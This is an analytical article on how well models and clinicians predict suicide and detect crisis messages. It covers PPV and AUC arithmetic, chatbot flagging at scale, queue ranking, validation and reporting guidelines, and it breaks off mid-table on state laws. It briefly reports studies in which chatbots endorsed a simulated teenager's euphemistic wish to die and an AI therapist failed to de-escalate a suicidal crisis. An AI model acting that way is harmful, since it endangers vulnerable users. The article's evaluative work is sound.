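A triage model can be useful even if it only matches a careful reader's judgment, but some services also want to predict who will attempt suicide or die by it. Such prediction is difficult with any kind of evidence. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 3,428 results from 50 years of research, drawn from 365 studies that followed people over time. The studies tested whether characteristics such as hopelessness or past self-injury predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over the 50 years.

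These studies rarely tested several risk factors together, and weak factors may be more useful in combination. Franklin and colleagues therefore recommended machine learning, which can weigh hundreds of factors at once. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 prediction models from 17 studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80. But when they predicted suicide deaths, most had a PPV of 1% or less, so at least 99 of every 100 people they flagged did not die by suicide during the follow-up.

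Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine learning models, 44 of them from 2020 or later. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the models had an AUC of 0.69 for suicide and 0.80 for self-harm treated in hospital. At a specificity of 95%, they identified 45% of the people who died by suicide and 46% of those who harmed themselves. Of the people flagged as at risk, 6% died by suicide and 17% harmed themselves (the PPV for each outcome). Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the older risk scales.

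The difference between Spittal and colleagues' PPV of 6% and Belsher and colleagues' 1% is mostly due to prevalence. Spittal and colleagues calculated the 6% for a group in which 0.7% of people die by suicide in a year. If only 0.1% did, the same models would have a PPV of about 1%.

Some of the pooled studies compared patients who had harmed themselves with a separately chosen group who had not. Their AUC was 0.93, but such comparisons tend to overstate accuracy. Judging by their titles, at least two of these studies were designed to detect attempts or emergencies already described in medical records, which is much easier than predicting future ones.

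The review also contains an error that makes low scores look less reassuring than they are. It reports that 90% to 96% of people whom the models rated as low-risk did not harm themselves. But only 2.1% of the whole group did, so even random sorting would have given a figure of about 97.9%. Based on the review's other figures, the correct range is about 98.7% to 99.6%. The correction doesn't change the finding that the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves.

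Clinicians do not forecast suicide attempts well either. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' own assessments had an AUC of 0.67 for attempts within a month and 0.60 for attempts within six months. The rarity of attempts does not explain these weak results, because AUC measures how well the clinicians ranked patients by risk and does not depend on prevalence. Attempts were also common in this group, at about 13% within the first month.

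*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a review published a month after Spittal and colleagues' paper, was more favourable. It covered 167 models, including many that used ordinary regression. When researchers tested models on new groups of patients, the median AUC was 0.81, and the review identified five models that did well. But researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 this way, and nearly all of those tests had a high risk of bias. Seena Fazel, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop OxMIS, one of the models it rates most highly.

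### Why a good AUC can go with a PPV below 1%

One of the largest studies shows how a model can rank people well and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Simon, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, used health records and depression questionnaires from seven American health systems. For visits to mental health specialists, their model had an AUC of 0.861 for suicide within 90 days. Based on the death rates they published for each band of scores, a million such visits would look like this:

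| Risk score | Visits | Followed by suicide within 90 days | Share followed by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 5% | 50,000 | 131 | 0.26% |
| Other 95% | 950,000 | 140 | 0.015% |
| All visits | 1,000,000 | 271 | 0.027% |

If we pick one visit that was followed by suicide and one that was not, the first will have the higher score 86% of the time. But nearly a million visits were not, and on average 14% of them, or about 139,000, score higher than a visit that was followed by suicide. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it compares visits one pair at a time.

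Defenders of prediction point to the same table, in which the highest 5% of scores include 48% of the visits followed by suicide. The suicide rate after those visits is about 18 times the rate after the rest. A health system that could telephone only one patient in 20 would reach far more people in danger by using the scores than by choosing at random. Forecasts are better for suicide attempts because attempts are more common than suicides. An attempt followed within 90 days of 5.4% of visits in the highest 5% of scores and 12.7% of visits in the highest 0.5%.

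The table counts visits instead of people. The study included 1,240 suicides, but about 3,700 visits were followed by a suicide within 90 days, because many patients had several visits in that period. Patients who came often count several times and have longer records for the model to use, so it may do worse at finding people who came once.

Shorter-term forecasts are more useful in a crisis, but they have lower PPVs because fewer people attempt suicide in a week than in a year. According to Spittal and colleagues, 6.5% of people who leave a psychiatric hospital are treated for self-harm within a year, and 2.1% within four weeks. Suppose a model is 20 times as likely to flag someone who will harm themselves as someone who won't, which is about twice as good as the models in the review. Its PPV would be 58% for the year and 30% for the four weeks. If the risk were spread evenly over the four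 weeks, the PPV for a single day would be about 1.5%. Judging that someone is at imminent risk therefore requires evidence of what is happening now, such as the person saying they have begun to prepare.

### Text and later attempts

Several of the models in Spittal and colleagues' review used text, but it came from health records written by clinicians. One, by Bittar and colleagues, predicted self-harm over the next 30 days. It found 63% of the cases, with a PPV of 61%, but a fifth of the people in the test were cases. At a prevalence of 2.1%, its PPV would be about 12%. Bhandarkar and colleagues' model, trained on patients' portal messages, is closer to what a clinic would use, and it was about as accurate as ordinary assessment tools. The Beijing hotline's test against later suicidal acts used transcripts of only 46 calls.

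There is better evidence on a single written question. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks how often the person has had thoughts of death or self-harm. In earlier research that Simon and colleagues describe, patients who answered "nearly every day" were seven times as likely to attempt suicide over the next 90 days, and six times as likely to die by suicide, as those who answered "not at all". The 6% of patients who reported such thoughts on more than half the days accounted for 35% of attempts and deaths. But a third of attempts and deaths were among patients who had reported no such thoughts, and a model that reads only what people disclose would probably miss many of these cases.

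### Flagging users of a chatbot

The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, but not on the number of users. If those three figures are the same, a service with a billion users has the same PPV as one with a thousand, but it flags many more people.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as the company estimated for ChatGPT in 2025, there are 1.8 million true cases a week. OpenAI does not publish its own sensitivity and specificity figures, so this example assumes a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It would find 1.71 million of the cases and miss 90,000. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 1,198 million users, or about 12 million people. Its PPV would be 12.5% (1.71 million true cases among 13.69 million flagged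 users).

Improving the sensitivity would hardly change this. A classifier that found every case would have a PPV of 13.1%. The specificity matters much more, as the table shows for a sensitivity of 95%:

| Specificity | True flags per week | False flags per week | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.71 million | 59.9 million | 2.8% |
| 99% | 1.71 million | 12.0 million | 12.5% |
| 99.86% | 1.71 million | 1.7 million | 50% |
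| 99.99% | 1.71 million | 0.12 million | 93% |

As a rule of thumb, for half of a classifier's flags to be right, its false positive rate must be about as low as the share of users who are true cases. OpenAI makes a similar point using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a very accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

These figures are for users over a whole week, and each message is another chance for the classifier to be wrong. If a harmless user sends 50 messages a week and the errors are independent, keeping the weekly false alarm rate at 1% per user requires a rate of about 0.02% per message, or one in 5,000. In practice the errors would cluster among certain users. For example, someone writing a crime novel might set off the classifier every evening.

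A true case here is someone whose messages contain explicit signs of planning or intent, but who may not be at imminent risk. If a tenth as many users were at imminent risk, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 1.4%. Imminent risk is also harder to identify than explicit signs, so the actual PPV would probably be lower.

If people spent five minutes checking each flag, 13.7 million weekly flags would take 1.14 million hours, or about 38,000 reviewers reading 30 hours a week each. With a specificity of 99.86%, the service would need about 9,500 reviewers.

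One solution is to screen flagged users a second time before a person reads anything. *Suicide prediction models* (2020), a review of the tools and their critics, recommends this kind of staged screening. If the second check kept 90% of the true cases and only 5% of the false alarms, the chatbot service would have 1.54 million true flags and 0.6 million false ones, a PPV of 72%. It would find 85.5% of all cases instead of 95%. But this calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, and two models that read the same conversation will often misunderstand the same joke. Asking the user a direct question should work better as a second check, because the answer is new evidence.

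### How much error each action can bear

Whether a PPV of 12.5% is good enough depends on what the service does with a flag. For any action, if the good done by acting on a correct flag is k times the harm done by acting on a mistaken one, the service should act when the chance that the flag is correct is above 1 ÷ (k + 1). For Cerebral's staff, k was 20, which gave the break-even point of about 5%.

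The other values of k in this table are invented, and a service would have to choose its own:

| Action | Assumed k | Act if the chance of a true case is above |
|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Move the person up a queue | 50 | 2% |
| Have a trained person read the conversation | 20 | 5% |
| Alert a relative | 3 | 25% |
| Send the police without consent | 1 | 50% |

The last column applies to each flag separately, whereas the PPV is an average over all flags. A classifier with a PPV of 12.5% will have some flags that are almost certainly right and many that are very doubtful. For the doubtful flags, the service could send the writer a helpline number. For the others, it could have someone read the text.

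The definition of a true case should also change as the action becomes more drastic. Suicidal ideation justifies offering a crisis line number or replying sooner. Sending the police only makes sense if the person is at imminent risk, so a 50% chance that someone has suicidal thoughts is nowhere near enough.

Showing someone a crisis line number by mistake does little harm, but showing one may also do little good, as some people who had used chatbots in a crisis never rang the line the chatbot suggested. Moving someone up a queue gets them to a counsellor sooner, and there is reasonable evidence that counsellors help. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies, including nine of telephone crisis lines and seven of text-based services. Distress and suicidal thoughts consistently fell after contact, except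 in an online peer forum, where 35% of users surveyed felt better and 12% felt worse. Most of this evidence covers short-term effects. People also tend to get in touch when they feel worst, so some would have felt better an hour later anyway.

Human review takes staff time and reduces privacy somewhat, but it can prevent more serious mistakes. A relative who is alerted may be kind and able to come immediately, but may also be the person the user fears, and the alert cannot be undone.

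### When a forecast is worth its cost

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, calculated how accurate a model must be for two kinds of help to be cost-effective. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor and offered help to those a model flagged. The cheaper kind was a safety plan and a few follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 a year and reduced suicide attempts by 17%. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which cost $1,088 and reduced attempts by 53%. They counted a programme as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health.

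| | Follow-up calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed for attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

So follow-up calls could be worthwhile even if only about one in 1,400 of the people called would otherwise have died by suicide within the year. These requirements are low because the calls are cheap and a death is an enormous loss. Doctors accept similar odds for other conditions. American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly stroke risk passes a threshold between 0.6% and 2%. Several existing suicide models, including Simon and colleagues', meet the requirement for calls.

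The result depends on how well the calls work. If they prevented half as many attempts, the PPV needed for attempts would double to 1.6%. The estimates of benefit come mostly from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after an attempt, and patients an algorithm picks out may respond differently. If the limit were $50,000 instead of $150,000, the calls would need a model with a sensitivity of 57%. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend pilot programmes and consider it too early to introduce any particular model widely.

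Spittal and colleagues object that a model can meet these requirements and still miss most of the people who will attempt suicide, leaving them without help. The objection is serious if a clinic would otherwise help everyone, as they and NICE recommend for people who have harmed themselves. It is much weaker in primary care, where most patients get no follow-up calls, so calling the highest-scoring 5% takes nothing away from the others. A clinic should be clear about whether it is using the model to offer extra help or to ration help that people already get.

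In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) add that critics focus too much on the PPV, which changes with the threshold. They want models to give each person a probability, which a clinician can weigh against the help on offer and the patient's circumstances. This is sensible but requires good calibration, and Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues found that researchers had checked calibration during development for only 9% of the models. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also accept that a high rate of false alarms can lead to "alarm fatigue", where staff stop taking alerts seriously. An economic model that assumes every flag gets the same attention leaves out this effect.

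### Sending emergency services

Emergency services can save the life of someone who has already begun an attempt, like the texter whom Crisis Text Line's software moved to the front of the queue in December 2017. Counsellors sometimes fail to call emergency services when they should. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study in which researchers listened to 1,431 calls to an American helpline. In two calls, the researchers started an emergency rescue because the helper had not done so for a caller at imminent risk. In half of the calls, the helpers did not ask about suicidal thoughts, so a second listener, or a model that prompted them to ask, could have been useful.

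But the danger often passes during the conversation. In a study of 100 recorded calls to an Australian children's helpline, which Hoffberg and colleagues also review, raters judged substantially fewer callers to be at imminent risk at the end of the call than at the beginning. About 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end. A service that sent the police on the basis of the first few minutes would have sent them to some children who needed only to talk. This is a reason to use a model's early flags to bring in a counsellor and to leave the decision about a rescue until later.

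It is hard to measure how many lives these rescues save. Many of the studies in Hoffberg and colleagues' review left out the callers at highest imminent risk, who are most likely to need a rescue. Comparing people the police visited with people they didn't would also be misleading, because the first group was in more danger to begin with.

Unwanted visits may also make people less honest. Young adults in Oregon described editing their texts so that nobody would send the police, and fear of being forced into hospital is a common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts from a therapist. Suppose 40 of 100 suicidal people mention their thoughts unprompted and half of the other 60 admit them when asked, so the service knows about 70. If fear of the police reduced the share who admit them when asked from 50% to 40%, the service would know about 64. If it also led 10 of the 40 who would have spoken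 unprompted to say nothing unless asked, the total would fall to 58. The service would lose the chance to help 12 people, and its accuracy figures would not show this because nobody would have labelled them as cases.

At Sahar's real mix of chats, between about a third and a half of the imminent-risk flags from Levi-Belz and colleagues' model matched a decision by staff to call in the authorities. If a helpline automatically sent the police in response to every such flag, about half to two-thirds of the visits would be ones its own staff would not have requested. If a chatbot company did the same with flags that had a PPV of 12.5%, seven in eight visits would go to people who had shown no explicit sign of planning or intent.

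### Ranking a queue

A model can make a queue safer even if it can't predict who will attempt suicide. Suppose ten texters are waiting for one counsellor, who spends 15 minutes with each, and one of the ten is about to make an attempt. If the counsellor answers them in random order, that texter will on average have 4.5 people ahead of them and wait about 68 minutes.

If a model with an AUC of 0.85 ranks the ten texters by risk, each of the other nine has a 15% chance of scoring higher than the texter in danger. On average, 1.35 people will be ahead, and the texter in danger will wait about 20 minutes. The total waiting time doesn't change, so the other nine each wait about five minutes longer on average. With an AUC of 0.69, which Levi-Belz and colleagues found for imminent risk, the texter in danger would wait about 42 minutes. That is still about 26 minutes less than without a model, but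 their model used the whole chat, and a queue model would have only the opening messages.

Suppose a counsellor has a queue of ten texters, and only one such queue in 100 includes anyone about to make an attempt. The person at the front would be about to make an attempt less than 1% of the time, which is far too low a chance to justify sending the police. But the counsellor will answer all ten texters anyway, so putting the wrong person first delays the others by only a few minutes.

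These averages can hide very long waits for some texters in danger. A model that put the texter in danger first in nine queues out of ten and last in the tenth would have an AUC of 0.90 and an average wait of under 14 minutes for these texters. But one in ten of them would wait two hours and 15 minutes, twice the average wait in random order, and many of those may give up before anyone replies.

The delays will also keep falling on the same kinds of texters, such as those who hint at their thoughts, use unfamiliar slang or write very little. On a busy night, new arrivals with higher scores may keep pushing them back in the queue, so that nobody reaches them at all.

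A service can limit the damage by reserving some replies for whoever has waited longest. If every third reply in the queue of ten were reserved this way, a texter who arrived first but was ranked last by the model would wait 30 minutes instead of 135. The texter ranked first would still get an immediate reply, and the one ranked third would wait 15 minutes longer. The service could also ask everyone about suicidal thoughts while they wait, as 988 does, and rank them again after they answer.

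## How text-based detection should be validated

A helpline that plans to rank its queue with a model needs to know how often the model will be wrong about the helpline's own texters. It can't learn this from another service's accuracy figures, because that service's messages, labels and threshold will be different. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline on reporting prediction models, that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A service can only test a model for a particular use at a particular time, and has to test it again when the use changes or time passes.

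### A sequence of tests

A service could work through seven steps:

1. Write down what the model should detect, over what period, whether it judges messages, conversations or people, and what staff will do about a flag.
2. Draw a random sample of the service's real messages, using enriched or invented cases only as a supplement.
3. Have trained readers label the sample without knowing what the model flagged.
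4. Fix the threshold, then run the model silently on new messages. Report its calibration, the cases it missed and how long it took to detect the others.
5. Test it separately by language, dialect, age and site, and on indirect wording.
6. Compare the whole service, including the staff who respond to flags, with usual care.
7. Link the results to later suicide attempts and deaths where law and consent allow, and keep checking the model for drift, meaning a loss of accuracy as users, language or software change.

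Recording what a model is meant to detect before testing it stops developers from later choosing the target on which it scores best. For example, if a model flags a woman who writes that she plans to stay alive until her sister's wedding, the flag is correct for suicidal ideation but probably a false alarm for imminent risk. Whether results are counted per message or per person matters as much, because a model that misses most crisis messages may still identify nearly everyone who sent them.

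The test sample should come from real traffic. Cerebral's Crisis Message Detector 1 flagged 88% of the harmless messages in an old set that its developers had enriched with crises, but it raised few false alarms in live use. A manager who saw only the first result would probably have rejected a useful system. Enriched or invented cases can also make a detector look better than it is if the crises are too obvious.

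Swaminathan and colleagues also split the old messages at random into training and test sets, so one patient's messages could end up in both. This can inflate accuracy, as can splitting clips from the same phone call across the two sets. Collins and colleagues advise against any overlap in participants, which means keeping all of a patient's messages in the same set.

Readers should not know which messages the model flagged, because that knowledge can influence their labels. Cerebral's specialists labelled live messages by pressing a button under an alert, so they knew the model had flagged every message they saw. Some may have accepted doubtful flags out of caution, or dismissed correct ones after a run of false alarms. For a validation study, the service could mix flagged and unflagged messages and hide the model's scores.

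During a silent run, staff handle messages as usual while the software records what it would have flagged. The service learns how many flags to expect before anyone relies on them. But researchers can't ethically ignore a flag that reveals an emergency nobody has noticed. They can score messages a day or two late, after staff have dealt with them, or have an independent clinician check the highest scores immediately and record each time they step in.

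A silent run could have revealed the miscalibration found in Cerebral's live month. The calibration intercept was −1.43, so the odds of a crisis were only about a quarter of what the scores implied (e^−1.43 ≈ 0.24). If the error were the same at every score, a message with a score of 20% would be a crisis only about 6% of the time, and the break-even point of about 5% would correspond to a raw score of about 17%. The scores were too high mainly between 10% and 50%, however, so a single correction would not fit perfectly. Swaminathan and colleagues accept the extra false alarms that inflated scores cause. Accepting them is reasonable when specialists can clear the alerts in a minute, but not if a service shows the percentages to staff as real probabilities.

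Validation should measure time to detection separately from sensitivity. Two chatbot classifiers could have the same sensitivity, each flagging 90% of dangerous conversations, while one typically flags them by the third message and the other by the fortieth, possibly hours later. Human readers can mark the first message that would have worried them, and researchers can count the messages and minutes from that message to the classifier's flag.

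### Who the average leaves out

A classifier can be accurate overall and still perform poorly for some users. According to Zuromski and colleagues, nearly all research on how chatbots handle suicide risk is in English, and none of the evaluations designed to imitate young people examined their real conversations with chatbots. They also cite a finding that Black youth in the United States are five times as likely as White youth to use chatbots for mental health support. A classifier that misinterpreted African American English would therefore perform poorly for some of the people most likely to use chatbots for this support.

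Euphemisms are another weak point. In one study that Zuromski and colleagues review, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. Teenagers' language also changes quickly, so a two-year-old test set may contain few expressions they still use.

Paired messages can isolate the effect of wording. Native speakers could rewrite 200 plain disclosures in slang, in a dialect or as hints, without changing the meaning. If a model detects 190 of the originals but only 140 of the rewritten versions, the wording is the likely cause. Human readers should label the rewritten messages too, because some hints may be too faint for anyone to recognise.

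Results for small groups are very uncertain. If a model finds 38 of 40 true cases in one age group, its sensitivity is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. If a service with users in six languages finds no significant difference between them, it still can't conclude that its model works equally well in all six. The service may have to pool data with other services, or have people read all messages in the languages where it has too few cases.

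### Counting the crises that nobody flagged

The crises that a model misses are hard to count when people check only the messages it flags. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, the model flags 1,000, and readers confirm that 500 of those are true crises. If the service assumes that the other 99,000 are harmless, it will report a sensitivity of 100%, no matter how many crises the model missed. This error is called verification bias.

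Now suppose trained readers check a random 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged messages and find four crises. That is 0.2%, which implies about 198 among all 99,000:

| | True crisis | Not a crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged (estimated) | 198 | 98,802 | 99,000 |
| Total | 698 | 99,302 | 100,000 |

The estimated sensitivity is 500 of 698, or 72%. The PPV is still 50%, because it depends only on flagged messages, and the specificity hardly changes. A service that tracked only false alarms would not notice the missed cases.

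The 72% estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only four missed crises that readers found. The exact 95% interval for the total number missed is about 54 to 506, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If readers checked 20,000 unflagged messages and found 40 crises, the estimate would still be 72%, but the range would narrow to roughly 65% to 78%. Finding none in the first 2,000 would still be consistent with up to about 150 missed crises and a sensitivity as low as 77%.

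Readers' mistakes also matter more when crises are this rare. If readers wrongly label one harmless message in 1,000 as a crisis, they will make about two such mistakes in 2,000 messages, which could account for half of the four crises they found. At least two more people should therefore check every apparent miss, meaning a message that readers labeled a crisis but the detector didn't flag. These checks won't find any real crises that the readers overlooked.

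A service can use its readers' time better by concentrating on unflagged messages with fairly high scores, then weighting the results to represent all the messages. Suppose 5,000 of the 99,000 scored just below the threshold. Reading 1,500 of those would give a good estimate of the near misses, but it would reveal nothing about the other 94,000, which include the indirect messages the model handled worst. To be reasonably confident that those 94,000 contain fewer than 50 crises, readers would have to check about 5,600 of them and find none. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 47 hours, which most clinics could manage for a one-off test.

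Cerebral did not take a random sample of its unflagged messages. Swaminathan and colleagues expected to learn of nearly every missed crisis because company policy required staff to pass all crises to the specialists, but staff can only pass on crises they recognise. If they overlooked one crisis in every 1,000 unflagged messages, about 100 more crises would have been missed, and the whole system's sensitivity would fall from 97% to about 81%.

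There is some evidence that staff did not miss that many crises. Among messages containing a listed term, 5.4% were recorded as crises in the live month, compared with 2.8% in an earlier random sample. If staff had missed most crises, the live figure would probably be lower. However, the specialists may have labelled more messages as crises because they could see the flags, and the patients had changed. The comparison also excludes the 90% of messages that contained no listed term.

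Reading unflagged messages also intrudes on people who gave no sign of needing attention. Clinic patients expect staff to read what they send, but a chatbot user who asked about a rash or a divorce may not expect a stranger to read it. A company could remove names and ask users to volunteer, but volunteers may differ from other users, and the people with the most to hide may be the least likely to agree.

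### How many cases a test needs

A test of sensitivity needs enough true cases, however many harmless messages it includes. To estimate a sensitivity of about 95% to within 3 percentage points in either direction, the number required is:

true cases = 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 203

The size of the random sample that contains this many cases depends on prevalence:

| What the test counts | Prevalence | Random sample needed |
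|---|---|---|
| Sahar chats with suicidal ideation | 17.5% | about 1,200 chats |
| Messages to Cerebral that indicate any kind of crisis | 0.55% | about 37,000 messages |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with explicit signs of planning or intent | 0.15% | about 135,000 users |
| ChatGPT messages with signs of ideation or intent | 0.05% | about 405,000 messages |

If imminent risk were a tenth as common as explicit signs of planning or intent, testing for it would require about 1.35 million randomly chosen users. The calculation also requires the cases to be independent. If five people wrote most of the 203 crisis messages, the test would mainly measure how well the model classifies messages from those five.

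Reading a week of conversations from 135,000 users, at five minutes per user, would take about 11,250 hours, or most of a year for eight people reading 30 hours a week. A large AI company could pay for that, but most helplines couldn't. A cheaper method is to run several very different detectors with low thresholds, read everything that any of them flags, and sample the rest at random. The random sample is essential because different language models often miss the same messages.

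Asking people directly can reveal cases that no one would find by reading their messages. A chatbot company could invite a random sample of users to answer the C-SSRS questions in writing, then check whether its classifier had flagged those who reported suicidal thoughts. The sample would include some people who had never mentioned suicide to the chatbot. The survey would miss users who declined or answered untruthfully. The company would also have to offer help to anyone who reported being in danger.

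### Testing the whole service

An accurate model may not help anyone if staff ignore its flags or have no time to respond, so the service also needs a trial. A helpline could decide at random whether to use the model on each shift. Randomising individual texters would work badly on a shared queue, because moving one texter up delays others, including those in the comparison group. The helpline could compare how long people in danger waited, how many texters left before anyone replied, how distressed texters were afterwards and how often counsellors sent the police. Readers who don't know whether the model was in use should identify the people in danger in the same way on both kinds of shift. Otherwise the trial could leave out people whom the model wrongly moved down the queue.

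A trial that measures suicide attempts would have to be much larger. If 2% of people attempted suicide within four weeks under usual care, and the new service reduced this to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Assigning whole shifts instead of individuals would raise the number further, because people who write on the same night tend to be similar. Most services will therefore have to measure waiting times and distress, and pool their data to study attempts.

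Testing has to continue after launch, but daily figures don't show drift reliably. Cerebral's daily sensitivity ranged from 89% to 100% in October 2022. With only about 17 known crises a day, missing two was enough to bring the figure below 90%, and chance alone would produce a few such days a month. Monthly figures would be more useful, along with a monthly review of a small random sample of unflagged messages. A service that uses another company's language model should repeat the silent test whenever the version changes.

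### When help changes the outcome

Later suicide attempts seem like the best reference label for a forecast, but a service tries to prevent the attempts that its model predicts. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 people would attempt suicide without extra help. The model flags 1,000 people, including 100 of the 200, and the help they get prevents half of their attempts:

| | Without extra help | With extra help |
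|---|---|---|
| Attempts among the 1,000 flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Attempts among the 9,000 not flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 50% | 33% |
| Apparent PPV | 10% | 5% |

When a service acts on a model's forecasts and prevents suicide attempts, the forecasts look less accurate even though the model hasn't changed. If the help prevented every attempt among the flagged people, every flag would look like a false positive. Retraining the model on these results would be dangerous, because it would learn to treat the warning signs it had used as harmless.

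The simplest remedy is to run the model on messages sent before the service began using it, then link the scores to what later happened to the people who wrote them. Staff will already have helped some of those people, so this measures the risk that remained under usual care. That is the right measure for deciding whether to offer additional help, though old messages may not reflect how people write now.

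Where help is scarce, a service can also assign it at random. Suppose 1,000 people have middling scores and there are enough staff to phone 500 of them. If the service chooses the 500 by lottery, it can use the other 500 to check how accurate the forecasts are without the calls, and compare the two groups to see whether the calls work. The lottery should exclude anyone who appears to be in immediate danger, and everyone should keep their usual care. This design is much harder to justify if the service has enough staff to phone all 1,000.

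Researchers can also compare people just above and just below the threshold. If staff phone everyone who scores at least 5%, people who score 4.9% and 5.1% should be almost the same apart from the call, so any sharp difference in later attempts is probably due to the call. The comparison doesn't measure how the call affects people with much higher scores, and because attempts are rare, it may take years to gather enough people close to the threshold.

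Even a well-designed study will have incomplete records. Hospital records include only the attempts that people seek treatment for, and death registers can misclassify suicides. Follow-up calls like the Beijing hotline's find some untreated attempts but miss people staff can't reach. A helpline that promises anonymity may have no lawful way to link a texter to any record. It could ask permission after the conversation, when the person is calmer, but should then report how those who agreed differed from those who refused.

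### Simulated users and real ones

Developers can test a chatbot on simulated users before it reaches anyone vulnerable. They can produce as many rare emergencies as they like, give every version the same scenarios and change one detail at a time. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for doing this before launch. The researchers ran 369 therapy sessions between six AI agents and 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems. The software tracked each patient's hopelessness and confidence throughout each session, because harm in therapy often builds gradually. In some sessions, the AI therapist failed to de-escalate a suicidal crisis.

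Steenstra and colleagues point out that human testers who only play patients can't be harmed by bad therapy, and they found no research showing that assessments with such actors can detect or predict adverse outcomes. But a simulated patient can't be harmed either. A rise in its hopelessness score shows how its designers expect a patient to react, and a real patient may react differently.

Checks on whether simulated users are realistic can also leave out people at risk. Vowels and colleagues compared K-Bench's simulated users with 50 real conversations and found that short passages were similar. But the real users had been speaking aloud, and the original studies had not let anyone who showed signs of risk continue. The comparison therefore covered only simulated users with no risk, so it can't show whether the suicidal ones write like suicidal people. About 160 of K-Bench's 200 scenarios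 involve danger, so the benchmark also can't show how many false alarms a chatbot would raise in ordinary use.

K-Bench is better at comparing how chatbots behave once they are in a difficult conversation. Scores for exploring the danger ranged from 22 to 93 out of 100, a large and useful difference. Vowels and colleagues keep the scenarios private so that companies can't train their models on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking the scenarios for mistakes, but an independent body with full access could solve that problem.

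It is reasonable to require a classifier to pass a simulated test before a silent run on real conversations, but the test can't replace the silent run. A language model playing a suicidal user may describe suicidal feelings more clearly than a frightened teenager would, and its phrasing may be unusually easy for a classifier built on a similar model to recognise.

Zuromski and colleagues propose a way to study real users with their consent. Researchers would follow high-risk adolescents, for example after a hospital stay, and ask them several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and where they had turned for support. The participants would either use a chatbot that the researchers ran or share transcripts from their own accounts. Researchers could then check whether the chatbot had detected danger on the days when a participant reported suicidal thoughts, which would test detection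 against participants' own reports instead of a reader's inferences. The participants would know that researchers might read their messages, so they might write more guardedly than usual.

### What researchers should report

Two guidelines cover most of the accuracy studies a service would run. TRIPOD+AI applies to models that estimate whether someone has a condition now or will have a particular outcome later. Its 27 main items include the outcome and time horizon, whether assessors were blind, how the researchers chose the sample size, how they handled any treatment people received, and accuracy in important subgroups. Researchers who altered the share of cases in their data should also explain any recalibration.

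STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, such as those testing how well an AI detects suicidal ideation in messages. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) updated an older guideline, adding or modifying items on matters such as datasets and algorithmic bias. Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, researchers state whether they fixed the cut-off in advance and whether the people who set the reference labels knew the AI's results. They also report whether the share of cases in their data matches that in the population where they intend to use the test, and whether anyone intervened between the AI's result and the reference label. These details would expose many of the problems in studies of suicide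 detection.

DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, when staff first use a system with real patients on a small scale. Collins and colleagues say it covers safety and human factors, meaning how people work with the software. For a crisis service, this would include how often staff overruled a flag and why, what errors occurred, and what the developers changed during this stage.

These guidelines improve reporting but can't guarantee a good study. A researcher can comply with an item on sample size by describing a sample that is far too small. Collins and colleagues warn against using TRIPOD+AI to grade quality. Cerebral's developers followed the original TRIPOD guideline but didn't sample their unflagged messages. They did disclose how they counted missed crises, which lets other people calculate how much this omission might matter.

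### What state laws require

In the United States, the main legal duties to detect suicidal users come from state laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven. All the laws require protocols for responding to suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring users to help such as 988. Most exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship. Software like Cerebral's, which only sorts messages for human staff, would not normally count as a companion chatbot.

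Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out the wording in three states:

| | Duty to detect | What the operator must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | Its protocol; from July 2027, a yearly report to the state with the number of crisis referrals |
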